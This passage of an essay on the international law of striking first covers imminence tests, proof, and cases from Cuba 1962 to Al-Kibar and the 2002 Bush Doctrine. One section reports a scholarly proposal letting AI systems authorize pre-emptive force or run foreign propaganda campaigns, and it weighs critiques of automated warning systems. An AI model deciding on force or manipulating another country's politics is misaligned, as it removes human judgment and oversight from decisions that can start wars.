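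Naderi's explanation does not account for Annan, who was Ghanaian, or the Panel, whose members came from every part of the world. Both accepted force against an imminent attack. A government that relies on anticipatory self-defense can therefore cite serious legal authority from beyond the West, but it cannot show that states in general agree, as a rule of customary law requires.

### What silence proves

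Most governments have published no detailed position, and they often say nothing when another state uses force. Some scholars treat this silence as acceptance of that state's legal claim. The International Law Commission, the UN body that helps codify international law, said in 2018 that a failure to react can be evidence of acceptance, but only if other states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

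*Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019), a Harvard Law School study of what silence can prove about the law on force, casts doubt on whether those conditions are usually met. Lewis and colleagues also compiled a catalogue of the Article 51 letters that states sent to the Security Council between October 24, 1945 and the end of 2018. It lists more than 400 letters, an average of five or six a year, with each letter's sender and date and whether the alleged threat came from a non-state actor. The letters cover every kind of self-defense claim, so the total does not measure how often states have claimed a right to strike first.

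*Silence and the Use of Force in International Law* (2019), a summary of the study by the same three authors, defines silence as the absence of any publicly discernible response, so a government that protests only in private would count as silent. It also finds that the UN does not routinely tell its members when an Article 51 letter arrives, so a state may fail to object because it did not know about the letter.

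Lewis and colleagues conclude that no amount of silence has a clear legal effect. They say that only certain "qualified" forms of silence may contribute to one, and that lawyers should not lightly presume that a silence qualifies. They find that scholars who treat silence as legally significant usually do so to support broader rights to use force. Examples include writings on Israel's 1976 raid at Entebbe airport in Uganda and on the campaign against the Islamic State group in Syria from 2014. If silence counted as consent, a few active military powers could change the law by writing letters that most governments never see.

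In February 2021, Mexico convened an informal Security Council meeting on Article 51, where 41 UN members spoke. According to Harvard Law School, they debated whether failing to answer a letter claiming self-defense can amount to acquiescence. Modirzadeh told them that states were shaping the law of self-defense against terrorism without the active and routine participation of most governments. She and her co-authors want the UN to inform every member promptly when a letter arrives, so that states can at least choose whether to stay silent.

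## What makes an attack imminent, and how sure must a state be?

Even governments that accept anticipatory self-defense disagree about when an attack becomes imminent. No treaty defines the word, and the International Court of Justice has never explained it. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, found that only the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia had explained in any detail how they use it. Some lawyers look only at how soon the attack will come. Others consider whether the attacker has committed to attacking, or whether the defender is about to lose its last chance to act. The choice of test can change the earliest lawful date for a strike by months.

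### Closeness in time

In a 2018 report on drone strikes, a group of British members of parliament used the ordinary meaning of "imminent" and reduced the test to the question "is the attack about to happen?" Noam Lubell, one of the few scholars to study the term at length, looks for a specific and identifiable attack that is reasonably certain to come in the foreseeable future. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, is stricter. He leaves open whether the law allows anticipatory self-defense at all, but argues that if it does, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that the defender has no time to try anything else.

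A claim that an attack is coming is easier to check when the attack is close, because an army that will attack tomorrow has usually made preparations that other governments can see. The attacker also has little time left to change its mind. Lubell separates timing from necessity, so in his view force can be unlawful even when an attack is imminent, if talks or the Security Council could prevent the attack.

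A test based only on time is flawed because it ignores the defender's situation. It may require a country to wait until the enemy's ships have left port, even if the country can stop the invasion only while they are still there.

### When the attacker is already committed

Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, avoids the problem of imminence with what he calls "interceptive" self-defense. Roscini describes this as a response to an attack that has started but has not yet produced its effects, which even a restrictive reading of Article 51 can allow. The dispute is then about when an attack begins. A missile in flight is an easy case, but a fleet that has sailed with orders to attack is harder because its government can still call it back.

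Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, uses a broader idea of commitment to describe the position of the United States and its allies. In his account, which O'Meara quotes, they treat an attack as imminent if the attacker has committed itself to a course that it will not abandon unless someone intervenes, regardless of exactly when or how the attack will come. Such a commitment is harder to observe than a fleet's movement, because it exists in the minds of a few leaders and other governments can only infer it.

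### The last window of opportunity

The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), in which a group of experts set out how international law applies to cyber warfare, contains a different test. As O'Meara quotes it, the critical question is whether a state that fails to act now would be unable to defend itself effectively when the attack starts. The last chance for an effective defense may come just before the attack or much earlier.

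The test appeals to lawyers who work on cyberattacks because malicious software can do its damage within seconds of activation. A defender who waits until the attack is close may be unable to respond in time. The best chance to act may come while the attackers are still preparing and the defender can find their equipment.

The test still requires a real attack to be on its way. A government cannot satisfy it merely by showing that a rival will soon become too strong to fight, and this distinguishes it from Oakley's "last chance" argument for preventive force. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart, because when the window closes depends partly on the defender's own limitations. A state with few bombers could claim a right to strike earlier than a state with many. In the title of a June 2025 essay that Roscini cites, Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, says the test "is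 Not the Law—And Shouldn't Be".

Supporters can cite a 1997 International Court of Justice judgment in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. The Court wrote that a distant peril can be "imminent" once it is certain and inevitable. However, it was discussing the plea of necessity, a separate excuse for breaking an international obligation. Lubell warns against applying that reasoning to war, although O'Meara thinks the law on force may not be so different. Lubell's caution seems right, since mistakenly bombing another country does much more harm than mistakenly stopping work on a dam.

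### The Bethlehem factors

In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published sixteen principles on self-defense against armed groups. He had developed them in detailed discussions with government representatives who had operational experience. Under the eighth principle, which O’Meara quotes in full, imminence depends on all the relevant circumstances, including:

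- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would belong to a coordinated series of armed acts that is still going on
- how large the attack would probably be, and how much harm it would do if nobody acted to reduce it
- whether the defender is likely to have other chances to act effectively with less harm to bystanders

Lawyers had proposed similar lists before. The Chatham House Principles, a British statement of the law from 2006, included the attacker's capability, its past attacks and the defender's geographical situation. Bethlehem's list was the first that governments adopted. The United States endorsed his factors in 2016, and the British and Australian attorneys general did so in 2017.

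None of the three governments has explained how much each factor counts. The severity of a threatened attack might make up for its low probability, or each factor might have to reach some minimum. It is also unclear whether the factors apply to threats from states as well as from armed groups.

The greatest difficulty is how little a state needs to know about the attack. The State Department's legal adviser said in 2016 that an attack can be imminent even without specific evidence of where it will happen or what form it will take. The British attorney general added that a state may not know when it will happen either. Critics thought this resembled the Bush administration's attempt in 2002 to adapt imminence to new threats. One critic, Victor Kattan, fears that Bethlehem's principles bring back preventive force "through the back door". Bethlehem replied that the American policy of 2016 differed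 materially from that of 2002. O'Meara largely agrees, because all three governments still refer to an identified attack rather than a general danger. But it is unclear in what sense a government has identified an attack if it does not know the time, place or method.

Past attacks can make up for some of this ignorance, because a group that has attacked repeatedly has proved that it is able and willing to attack. The American legal adviser went further and argued that a state that has lawfully begun to fight an armed group need not reassess imminence before each strike as long as hostilities continue. O'Meara disagrees. He argues in his article that an attack that is over cannot by itself justify more force, so the right of self-defense continues only if another attack is imminent.

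In 2015, during the campaign against the Islamic State group, the Security Council declared that the group had the capability and intention to carry out further attacks. Marc Weller, an international lawyer, described the result as "permanent imminence". If an attack is always imminent, imminence no longer limits when a state may use force. O'Meara suggests that the right to use force should end once military action has weakened a group enough for police work to deal with what remains.

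### Is imminence just necessity?

Lawyers call a test that weighs several factors "contextual imminence". O'Meara argues that it is the same as the test of necessity. A government applying it must consider how likely and how serious the attack is, how long it can wait and what else it could do. Those judgments already decide whether force is necessary, so calling the attack "imminent" adds nothing. Under the contextual test, an attack is not imminent if peaceful means would work. Lubell would say that the attack may be imminent but force is unnecessary.

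Webster's formula gives the argument some support because it describes the need for self-defense rather than the attack itself. The British attorney general got this point wrong in 2017.

O'Meara thinks that even without imminence as a separate requirement, necessity is strict enough to prevent governments from striking whenever they feel threatened. A state must have positively identified a future armed attack, and force must be its only reasonable option at that moment. Both conditions are harder to meet when the expected attack is further away, because the forecast is less reliable, the attacker may reconsider and there is more time for diplomacy.

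Roscini also treats imminence as a sign that force is necessary, but he requires a state to establish first that an armed attack is under way or, if the law allows anticipatory self-defense, at least imminent. The state considers whether force is necessary only after that. The order matters because a government that starts with necessity can easily shift from "we must stop this attack" to "we must stop this program". In O'Meara's version, the main protection against this is the requirement of an identified attack, which the American and British statements have already weakened.

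### Letting an AI look further ahead

If a threat's distance in time matters mainly because forecasts are unreliable, better forecasts might justify earlier action. Grimal and Pollard defended this idea in 2022 in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*. They imagined future AI systems that predict an adversary's behavior and choose how to respond. They would let such a system authorize "pre-emptive" self-defense, by which they mean action against a grave threat that is not yet imminent.

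Grimal and Pollard's argument depends on moving the necessity test forward in time. A government that expects an attack in 2029 cannot easily claim in 2021 that it has reached its last resort, since it has eight years to try something else. They would have the AI calculate what the position will be in 2029 by examining every move and countermove, as a chess program does. If it found that the attack would come unless the state acted, and that acting would be a last resort in 2029, the state could act in 2021.

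They require the system to first verify a threat that breaches the UN Charter and would become grave enough to count as an armed attack or serious use of force. They also require it to choose only military targets, avoid causing excessive civilian harm, and consider the aftermath, including whether the damage can be repaired.

Grimal and Pollard concentrate on "influence communications", which include propaganda and disinformation, rather than missile strikes. An AI might, for example, encourage a hostile country's neighbor to reclaim disputed territory so that the hostile army has to leave. They call this "self-defense by proxy" because someone else applies the force. They also raise the possibility that an AI could authorize direct force if no other reasonable course remained, but they do not settle the question.

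Roscini objects that those who would use AI forecasts to justify force mistake probability for certainty. Unlike chess, which has two players and fixed rules, international politics has an unlimited number of variables. An AI can describe possible futures, he argues, but it cannot establish with enough certainty which one will happen. Even a correct forecast would not show that force was necessary, because the state would still have to prove that peaceful means could not prevent the attack, and an earlier warning would give it more time to try them.

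Grimal and Pollard accept that doubts about perfect prediction were reasonable when they wrote, but they argue that the law should not assume future systems will be like past ones. More capable systems would answer only part of Roscini's objection. A system that could steer another country's politics with propaganda might well find a way to prevent the attack without force, in which case force would not be a last resort.

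### One attack, four dates

An example shows how much the tests differ. Suppose a hostile state, Vesta, plans to fire 40 missiles at its neighbor, Orland, on December 1.

- **January 10:** Vesta's leaders secretly decide to attack as soon as they have the missiles.
- **June 1:** A factory starts to build them.
- **November 1:** Trucks carry the finished missiles toward the border, where crews will hide them in forests.
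- **December 1:** The crews begin fueling at 4 a.m. for a launch at 6 a.m.

Orland learns of each step as it happens. It could bomb the factory in June, but it will have another good chance in November. By November 1, Vesta has refused all talks and a veto has blocked Security Council action. Orland's aircraft could then destroy 34 of the 40 missiles while they are on the road, and its missile defenses, which can stop eight, could deal with the other six. By December 1, the aircraft could find and destroy only 10 missiles in the forests. The defenses would stop eight of the other 30, and 22 would get through.

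| Test | Jan. 10: decision | June 1: building | Nov. 1: deployment | Dec. 1: fueling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception of an attack that has begun | No | No | No | Arguable; clear at launch |
| Closeness in time | No | No | Probably not, with 30 days left | Yes |
| Last window of opportunity | No | No, a later chance remains | Yes | Yes |
| Bethlehem factors | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
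| Necessity, with an identified attack | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI forecast under Grimal and Pollard's proposal | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |

The important disagreement is about whether Orland may strike on November 1. If it has to wait until the attack is close in time, it suffers 22 missile strikes that it could have prevented. Using its last good chance would protect it completely, but Orland would start the shooting a month before Vesta planned to. The Bethlehem factors probably favor Orland because the attack is likely, grave and hard to stop later, although it is not close in time and Vesta has no record of earlier attacks.

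The date moves much further if tunnels lead from the factory to the forests, because the missiles will then be out of reach once they are built. Orland's last good chance comes in June, 183 days before the attack. Under the last-window test, it could bomb the factory then, but only if peaceful means had already failed and it could prove that the attack was coming. To outsiders, the bombing would look exactly like a preventive strike on a weapons program. A test based on the attacker's commitment could allow force even earlier, because Vesta's leaders might have made a firm decision in January.

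The example unrealistically gives Orland perfect information. A real government would have to consider that the trucks might be part of an exercise or a bluff. If it put the chance of an attack at 80 percent on November 1 and struck first, it would be accepting a one-in-five chance of starting a war that Vesta did not intend.

### What a state has to prove

The International Court of Justice closely examined the evidence for a self-defense claim in *Oil Platforms* (2003). The case concerned American attacks on Iranian oil installations in the Persian Gulf, including one in April 1988, after a mine had severely damaged a US warship. The United States had to prove both that Iran had attacked it and that the platforms were legitimate military targets. Roscini reports that the judges found too little evidence that the platforms had a military character.

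The judges also found the American response disproportionate. Nobody had established who laid the mine, the ship had not sunk and no one had died, yet the wider American operation destroyed two Iranian frigates and other vessels and aircraft. The judges described the requirement of necessity as "strict and objective", leaving no room for any "measure of discretion". A court will therefore not accept a use of force merely because the government sincerely believed it was necessary.

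Experts could inspect the damaged ship in that case, but a state that strikes first has only a prediction. It should expect judges to examine its evidence at least as closely. International law has no uniform standard of proof, however, and sets no minimum probability for a forecast.

The American, British and Australian governments say that they need "a reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent. Bethlehem explained the phrase as requiring a high degree of confidence, reliably supported by credible information and all other reasonably available information. In 2020 South Africa told the Security Council that a threat must be "credible, real and objectively verifiable". These standards are similar, but verification is often impossible because governments keep their best intelligence secret. A successful strike also prevents the attack that would have proved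 the forecast right.

After the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, President Trump said that Soleimani had been planning attacks on four embassies, but his defense secretary said he had seen no evidence of this. O'Meara argues that outside reviewers should be satisfied that the attack would have happened if the state had not acted. This standard is sensible, but few governments publish enough evidence for anyone to apply it.

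### Does an honest mistake excuse a state?

On a strict reading of Article 51, the right of self-defense exists only if there really is an armed attack. A state that uses force because it misjudged the facts has therefore broken the law, even if it followed the evidence carefully and acted in good faith.

Some state practice supports a more lenient rule. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down. The United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for such a mistake. Several other governments, including those of the United Kingdom, France, Japan and Brazil, seemed to agree. The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual* likewise judges a state's decision by the information available at the time, not by what emerges later.

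Milanovic has tentatively concluded that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake might excuse a state's reaction when it had no time to deliberate. This would help a ship's captain with seconds to decide much more than a government that had planned an air campaign for months, since the government had time to check its evidence and look for other explanations.

A lenient rule is also unfair to an innocent target, which would lose its own right of self-defense if a reasonable mistake made the first strike lawful. It would be fairer to treat the mistake as an excuse that reduces the attacker's responsibility without making the attack lawful. The target could then still defend itself and might be entitled to compensation.

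### When an AI system gives the warning

AI can help a government meet these standards. Roscini describes systems that could search military, diplomatic and public information for signs of an attack, estimate its likely scale and test possible responses in simulated crises. They might find a peaceful alternative that officials had missed. He adds that AI could also raise the standard of care, because a state must consider all the information reasonably available to it and AI makes more available.

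He is less optimistic that AI can judge necessity itself, because he thinks an idea such as "reasonable" is hard to turn into computer code. That objection applies better to systems that follow programmed rules than to today's language models, which can work with a legal standard written in ordinary words. It is harder to know whether the models' judgment is reliable, because few armed attacks have occurred since 1945, and their circumstances vary so much that past cases may be a poor guide to the next one.

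An accurate warning system can also mislead when attacks are rare. Suppose one tense week in every 1,000 ends in an attack, and a warning system detects 99 percent of coming attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the other weeks. Over 100,000 tense weeks, it would correctly warn of 99 of the 100 attacks but also give 999 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its warnings would be right. A government that trusted the 99 percent figure and launched a strike after a warning would usually be attacking a country that had no plan to attack.

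An enemy or a third state could make the errors worse by feeding the system false data or disguising the origin of a cyberattack. Officials may also trust the system too much. Roscini warns that large amounts of data and short deadlines can reduce the human decision-maker to "a rubber stamp". He argues that a system that rates an attack as 90 percent likely would at least have to show the grounds for that estimate, so that officials could question them before a strike and others could review them afterward.

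People sometimes refuse to act on alarming evidence. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys gives an example from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American ships were dropping practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. Its officers had heard nothing from their command for two days, and they could fire its nuclear torpedoes without further permission from Moscow. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, did not believe the Americans were attacking and withheld the consent needed for a launch.

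Leys argues that, with the right rules, autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law and prevent unintended escalation. An unmanned submarine has no frightened crew to protect, so its owner can risk letting the other side fire first. But the lack of a crew may also tempt governments to send such weapons into crises that they would otherwise keep their forces out of.

If a machine starts a fight by mistake, the state that deployed it cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Suppose Orland lets an automatic system fire at Vesta's missiles, and the system mistakes a fueling exercise for preparations to launch and fires. Under a strict reading of the Charter, Orland has broken the law. Under the more lenient rule, the strike's legality depends on whether Orland acted reasonably, and Orland made most of the relevant decisions long before the crisis. It would have to show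 that it had used good data, tested the system in realistic conditions and protected it against hackers. It could not easily claim that it had no time to deliberate, because it had years to decide how the system should behave.

Orland might also argue that another country had secretly corrupted the system. The law of state responsibility excuses an act caused by an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control, but not if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or it had accepted the risk. Hacking is a well-known danger for military software, so this defense would probably fail unless Orland's security had been very good. Whatever the cause, Orland would need to tell Vesta about the error at once and share its technical records, because Vesta might otherwise reasonably conclude that a war had begun and respond in self-defense.

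## How did other states judge the first strikes of 1962 to 2007?

First strikes are evidence of how far self-defense extends under customary law. A case is strong evidence only if the acting state openly claimed a right to strike first and other governments responded to that claim. Of the four best-known cases between 1962 and 2007, only Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 clearly meets both conditions.

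### Cuba, 1962

In mid-October 1962, an American spy plane photographed launchers in Cuba for Soviet nuclear missiles that could reach Washington, Miami and New Orleans. President Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the sites, but he chose a naval "quarantine" to stop ships carrying offensive weapons to the island.

Kennedy's lawyers disagreed about self-defense, as Just Security's *International Law was Key to Solving the Cold War’s Greatest Crisis* recounts. The Justice Department advised that anticipatory self-defense had a long history and cited the *Caroline*. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, thought this did not take the law seriously. He argued that placing threatening weapons near a country is not the same as threatening to use them, and that such a broad theory would let every government judge its own case.

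The United States relied on the Rio Treaty of 1947 rather than Article 51. Members of this defense pact can agree on joint measures, including armed force, to keep the peace in the Americas. (Whether a regional organization can authorize force without the Security Council is a separate question.) American officials also said that the quarantine fell short of a traditional blockade, which would have implied a state of war. According to the historian Colman, some observers found this hard to accept.

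On October 23, the Organization of American States (OAS) approved the quarantine. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that only Uruguay abstained, because its ambassador had no instructions, and that it changed its vote to yes the next day. Cuba, which the OAS had expelled earlier that year, did not vote. Sweden protested against the quarantine, and the Security Council debated the crisis without adopting a resolution. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, had at first opposed going to the OAS because he feared losing the vote. He later wrote that its approval had changed the United States from "an outlaw" into a country acting lawfully with twenty allies.

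The episode shows that a powerful government facing nuclear missiles near its coast preferred not to rely on anticipatory self-defense. The Justice Department had supported such a claim, so the episode does not show that the government thought it unlawful. The OAS members cannot have endorsed a claim that the United States never made. Stopping ships is also much milder than bombing another country.

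Scholars argued anyway about whether the quarantine was lawful self-defense. In 1963, Quincy Wright concluded that it was not, and *The Soviet-Cuban Quarantine and Self-Defense* disagreed with him in the same journal.

### Egypt, 1967

In May 1967, Egypt expelled the UN peacekeepers stationed on its side of the border with Israel, massed troops in Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to ships bound for the Israeli port of Eilat. On June 5, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Jordan then attacked Israel. By June 10, Israel had captured Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

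Israel initially said it was responding to an Egyptian attack, rather than acting in anticipatory self-defense. Its ambassador told the Security Council on June 5 that Egyptian armored columns had advanced toward the border that morning and that Egyptian aircraft had taken off toward Israel. The next day, Foreign Minister Abba Eban repeated that Egypt had moved first and invoked Article 51. Israel also called the closure of the straits an act of war.

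The story about the Egyptian advance was untrue, and later defenses of the strike relied on the danger Israel had faced. Even that danger was uncertain. Menachem Begin, a member of the Israeli cabinet in 1967, said as prime minister in 1982 that the troops in Sinai did not prove Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was about to attack, and that "we decided to attack him."

The Security Council called for a cease-fire on June 6 without blaming either side. The Soviet Union and the Arab states then tried and failed to have the UN condemn Israel as the aggressor.

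Lawyers draw opposite lessons from that failure. Stephen Schwebel, an American who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, wrote in 1970 that the blockade, the massed troops and the expulsion of the peacekeepers showed that Israel had acted defensively. He counted the failed attempts at condemnation as further evidence. An article in JUSTICE, a journal published by an association of Jewish lawyers, quotes this passage and calls the 1967 strike "a clear precedent" for Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. On this view, governments had a chance to condemn a first strike against a massed army and refused.

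The opposing view is that governments cannot have accepted a legal claim Israel did not make. Some that refused to condemn Israel may have believed its account of June 5. Others may have thought the blockade was itself an armed attack, or may simply have sided with Israel against the Soviet Union's allies. Schwebel himself wrote of a response to both "the threat and use of force".

The doubters have the better argument, because nobody can tell which of these reasons decided each government's vote. The vote does show that many states were unwilling to call Israel the aggressor when it faced a hostile army on its border and a blockade. That is of limited help to a government that wants to bomb a weapons program, which may face neither.

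### Osirak, 1981

On June 7, 1981, fourteen Israeli fighter jets attacked Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. They destroyed it in two minutes and killed four people, including a French technician. Ruys (2018) writes in *Israel’s Airstrike Against Iraq’s Osiraq Nuclear Reactor* that no country had openly attacked another's nuclear facilities before.

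This time Israel did claim a right to act first. It reported the raid to the Security Council the next day. At the UN Security Council's *2280th Meeting* (1981), on June 12, Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, argued that the raid was self-defense "well within the meaning of Article 51". He said that Iraq considered itself at war with Israel, had insisted on weapons-grade uranium as fuel, and had too much oil to need nuclear power. He added that Israel had protested to Iraq's suppliers for years without success, that the reactor would start up within weeks, and that bombing it after that would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad.

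This resembles the last-window test, but that test concerns a state's last chance to stop an identified attack, whereas Israel was about to lose its chance to bomb a reactor safely. Blum did not expect Iraq to be able to build nuclear weapons until the mid-1980s. He addressed this problem by arguing at the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981) that the *Caroline* principles were absurd for a state facing nuclear destruction.

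Blum also quoted Humphrey Waldock, then the president of the International Court of Justice, who had written that it would be "a travesty" to make a state wait for a first and perhaps fatal blow. An Iraqi delegate then read the passage in full, including the parts Blum had omitted. Waldock had required that UN action be obstructed, delayed or inadequate, and that the attack be imminent "within the strict doctrine of the Caroline".

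### How governments answered Israel's claim

Ruys found that every other state that joined the UN debates condemned the raid on Osirak. Many relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose director general, Sigvard Eklund, told the Council that inspectors had accounted for all of Iraq's nuclear fuel in January. The reactor could have produced perhaps eight kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb, but only if Iraq surrounded the core with a uranium blanket that inspectors could easily see. Blum replied that inspectors came only a few times a year, usually gave notice and could examine only what Iraq had declared.

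Governments gave different reasons for rejecting self-defense, and the reasons have different implications for anticipatory claims.

| Objection | Governments that raised it | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| No armed attack had occurred | China, Mexico, Spain, Uganda | A state may not strike first |
| No attack was imminent | United Kingdom, Niger | A state may be able to strike first if an attack is imminent |
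| Israel had not exhausted peaceful means | United States, Japan, Philippines | Leaves open whether force would be lawful once diplomacy fails |

The British delegate said there had been "no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defence", which echoes Webster. Many governments also objected to the principle behind Israel's claim. Sweden warned that this principle could extend self-defense "almost limitlessly" to cover any future danger a state chose to imagine.

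On June 19, the UN Security Council voted 15 to 0 for *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which "strongly condemns the military attack by Israel in clear violation of the Charter". The resolution also called on Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats and to open its nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection. It recognized Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program and to "appropriate redress". It did not call the raid aggression or impose sanctions, and Iraq blamed the American veto for the lack of sanctions. In November, the General Assembly did condemn the raid as aggression, by 109 votes to 2 (Israel and the United States), with 34 abstentions.

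Resolution 487 does not mention self-defense or Article 51, so the members could agree that Israel had broken the Charter without agreeing on whether a state may ever strike first.

### The American explanation

The United States voted for the resolution, although it was Israel's closest ally and could have vetoed it. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said the United States had concluded that Israel violated the Charter because Israel "failed to exhaust peaceful means". Taken alone, this might suggest that bombing the reactor would have been lawful if Israel had tried more diplomacy first.

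Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, a 2026 analysis of the war with Iran, includes a stricter statement of the American view. According to that statement, there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and a state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". On this reasoning, even a finished weapon does not justify a strike without evidence that its owner plans to use it.

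The Reagan administration was more hesitant at home. Walter Stoessel, the acting secretary of state, told senators that the issue was in essence "political rather than legal", according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981). He said the United States had its own misgivings about Iraq's nuclear program. The administration had suspended delivery of four F-16 fighters to Israel but had not decided whether Israel had broken the American law on the use of exported arms.

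### What the Osirak debate proves

Ruys concludes that governments categorically rejected preventive force in 1981 but were divided over force against an imminent attack. The record supports both conclusions. Israel had asked other states to accept a wider right of self-defense for the nuclear age, and none did. But the governments that objected only that no attack was imminent did not rule out anticipatory self-defense.

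Most governments accepted the IAEA's assurances, so they did not have to judge a strike on a proven weapons program. A defender of preventive force can therefore argue that they rejected Israel's evidence more than its legal theory. That explains part of the reaction, but governments also gave many speeches against the theory itself. There is little support for the suspicion that they privately welcomed the raid they condemned. Ireland raised that suspicion in the UN Security Council to deny it, and called the raid wrong in itself.

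A few scholars defended the raid on grounds other than self-defense. In *Israel’s Air Strike Upon the Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*, D'Amato (1983) recalled that he had first argued that the raid was lawful but that Israel owed Iraq compensation. He reasoned that the raid fell outside Article 2(4) because it took no territory and left Iraq politically independent, an argument Ruys rejects. Yoram Dinstein argued that Israel and Iraq were still legally at war, but the Charter has no exception for old wars without a peace treaty, and Israel itself preferred to claim self-defense.

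### Was Israel right in hindsight?

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program, and some scholars felt this vindicated Israel. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post argues that the UN and the United States were "tangibly mistaken" in 1981. This argument has some force, because Israel had judged Saddam Hussein's ambitions better than the governments that condemned it. If Iraq had possessed a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, other states might not have dared to drive it from Kuwait.

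The weapons program that inspectors found in 1991 showed that Iraq wanted a bomb, but not that it was about to attack Israel when Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. It is also unclear how much the raid achieved. Ruys cites scholars who think it may have strengthened Arab states' nuclear ambitions. France had told the Council that a country seeking a bomb would find simpler methods than a reactor like Osirak, such as buying centrifuges to enrich uranium. The program found in 1991 did rely mainly on enrichment.

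Even a completely good result would not have set a legal precedent, because a government can be glad that a reactor is gone without accepting that bombing it was legal.

Israel's enemies could also use such a precedent. Iraq told the Security Council in 1981 that Israel's reactor at Dimona could make enough plutonium each year for a bomb. If a hostile neighbor's nuclear capacity were enough to justify force, Iraq could have claimed the right to bomb Dimona.

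### Al-Kibar, 2007

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al-Kibar in eastern Syria. Anonymous sources said it was a nuclear facility, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. The public knew almost nothing at first. *An unusual silence* (Green, 2007), written seven weeks after the raid, placed the raid in a different part of Syria and noted how little the usually vocal Israeli government had said.

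Israel made no legal claim about its 2007 raid on Al-Kibar. It sent no Article 51 letter and did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018. *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris, 2018) points out that even then Israel did not say it had acted in self-defense.

Few governments condemned the 2007 strike on Syria, and the Security Council took no action. In *Question on 2007 Strike Against Syria and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Lederman (2012) contrasts this "virtual silence" with the reaction to the strike on Osirak.

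Some writers interpreted the silence as approval. In an October 2007 opinion article that Daily Alert excerpted, Joshua Muravchik wrote that most governments believed Israel had hit a nuclear project and that none were displeased. If Muravchik was right, opinion had changed a good deal since 1981. Lawfare more cautiously calls the raid "a data point on state practice" that does not settle the debate about using force against nuclear threats.

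Opinio Juris denies that the silence has any legal effect. The circumstances did not call for a reaction under the International Law Commission's test, because governments do not have to answer a legal argument that nobody has made. This view is more convincing, since Muravchik describes political relief rather than agreement about the law. Other governments also had little to respond to, because Israel would not say what it had done and Syria denied having a reactor.

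France had built Osirak openly and inspectors visited it regularly, whereas Syria had kept Al-Kibar secret from them. Some governments may have found the raid on Al-Kibar easier to justify for that reason, but they did not say so.

Israel's silence is just as hard to interpret. Israel may have doubted that other states would accept a claim of self-defense, or it may have wanted to avoid a public humiliation that would have pushed Syria to retaliate. But the raid shows that a state can destroy a suspected reactor with few diplomatic consequences if neither side wants to talk about it.

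## Did the Bush Doctrine change the law?

In 1981, the United States held that a state's capacity to destroy another did not by itself justify defensive force. In 2002, the year after al-Qaeda's September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush's administration announced that it would act against hostile states before they could threaten anyone with weapons of mass destruction, a policy that became known as the Bush Doctrine. The United States invaded Iraq six months later, but it justified the invasion to the UN mainly on other grounds.

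### The strategy of September 2002

Bush signed the National Security Strategy on September 17, 2002. In its introduction, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *A Distinctly American Internationalism* (2002), he promised to act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed." The White House set out the legal argument in the fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*. The chapter starts from the familiar rule that a nation may defend itself against an imminent attack. The administration wrote that lawyers had usually looked for "a visible mobilization of armies, navies, and air forces preparing to attack," but that terrorists and "rogue states" would use weapons that are easy to hide and deliver without warning. It concluded that the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to what its present enemies wanted and were able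 to do.

The adaptation replaces the expected attack with capability and makes intent easier to show. Under it, the United States must stop its enemies "before they are able to threaten or use weapons of mass destruction," so it must prevent them from acquiring such weapons, which may happen years before any attack. As evidence of intent, the chapter describes rogue states as brutal to their own people, contemptuous of treaties, eager for such weapons, supportive of terrorism and full of hatred for the United States. A government could fit that description without planning an attack.

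The 2002 strategy departs furthest from Webster in its treatment of uncertainty. Webster put the burden of proof on the state that used force. In the strategy, a greater threat makes the case for action more compelling, "even if uncertainty remains" about when and where the enemy will attack. On this reasoning, a state can act without knowing when an attack will come if the threatened harm is severe enough.

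The chapter also sets limits. The United States would not use force against every emerging threat, other nations should not use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression, and each action would aim to eliminate "a specific threat." But the administration offered no rule for telling a genuine case from a pretext. India could have applied the same reasoning to Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons and which India accused of sponsoring terrorists. Elsewhere in the strategy, the administration took credit for helping to reduce tensions between the two countries.

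### What the administration's lawyers thought it meant

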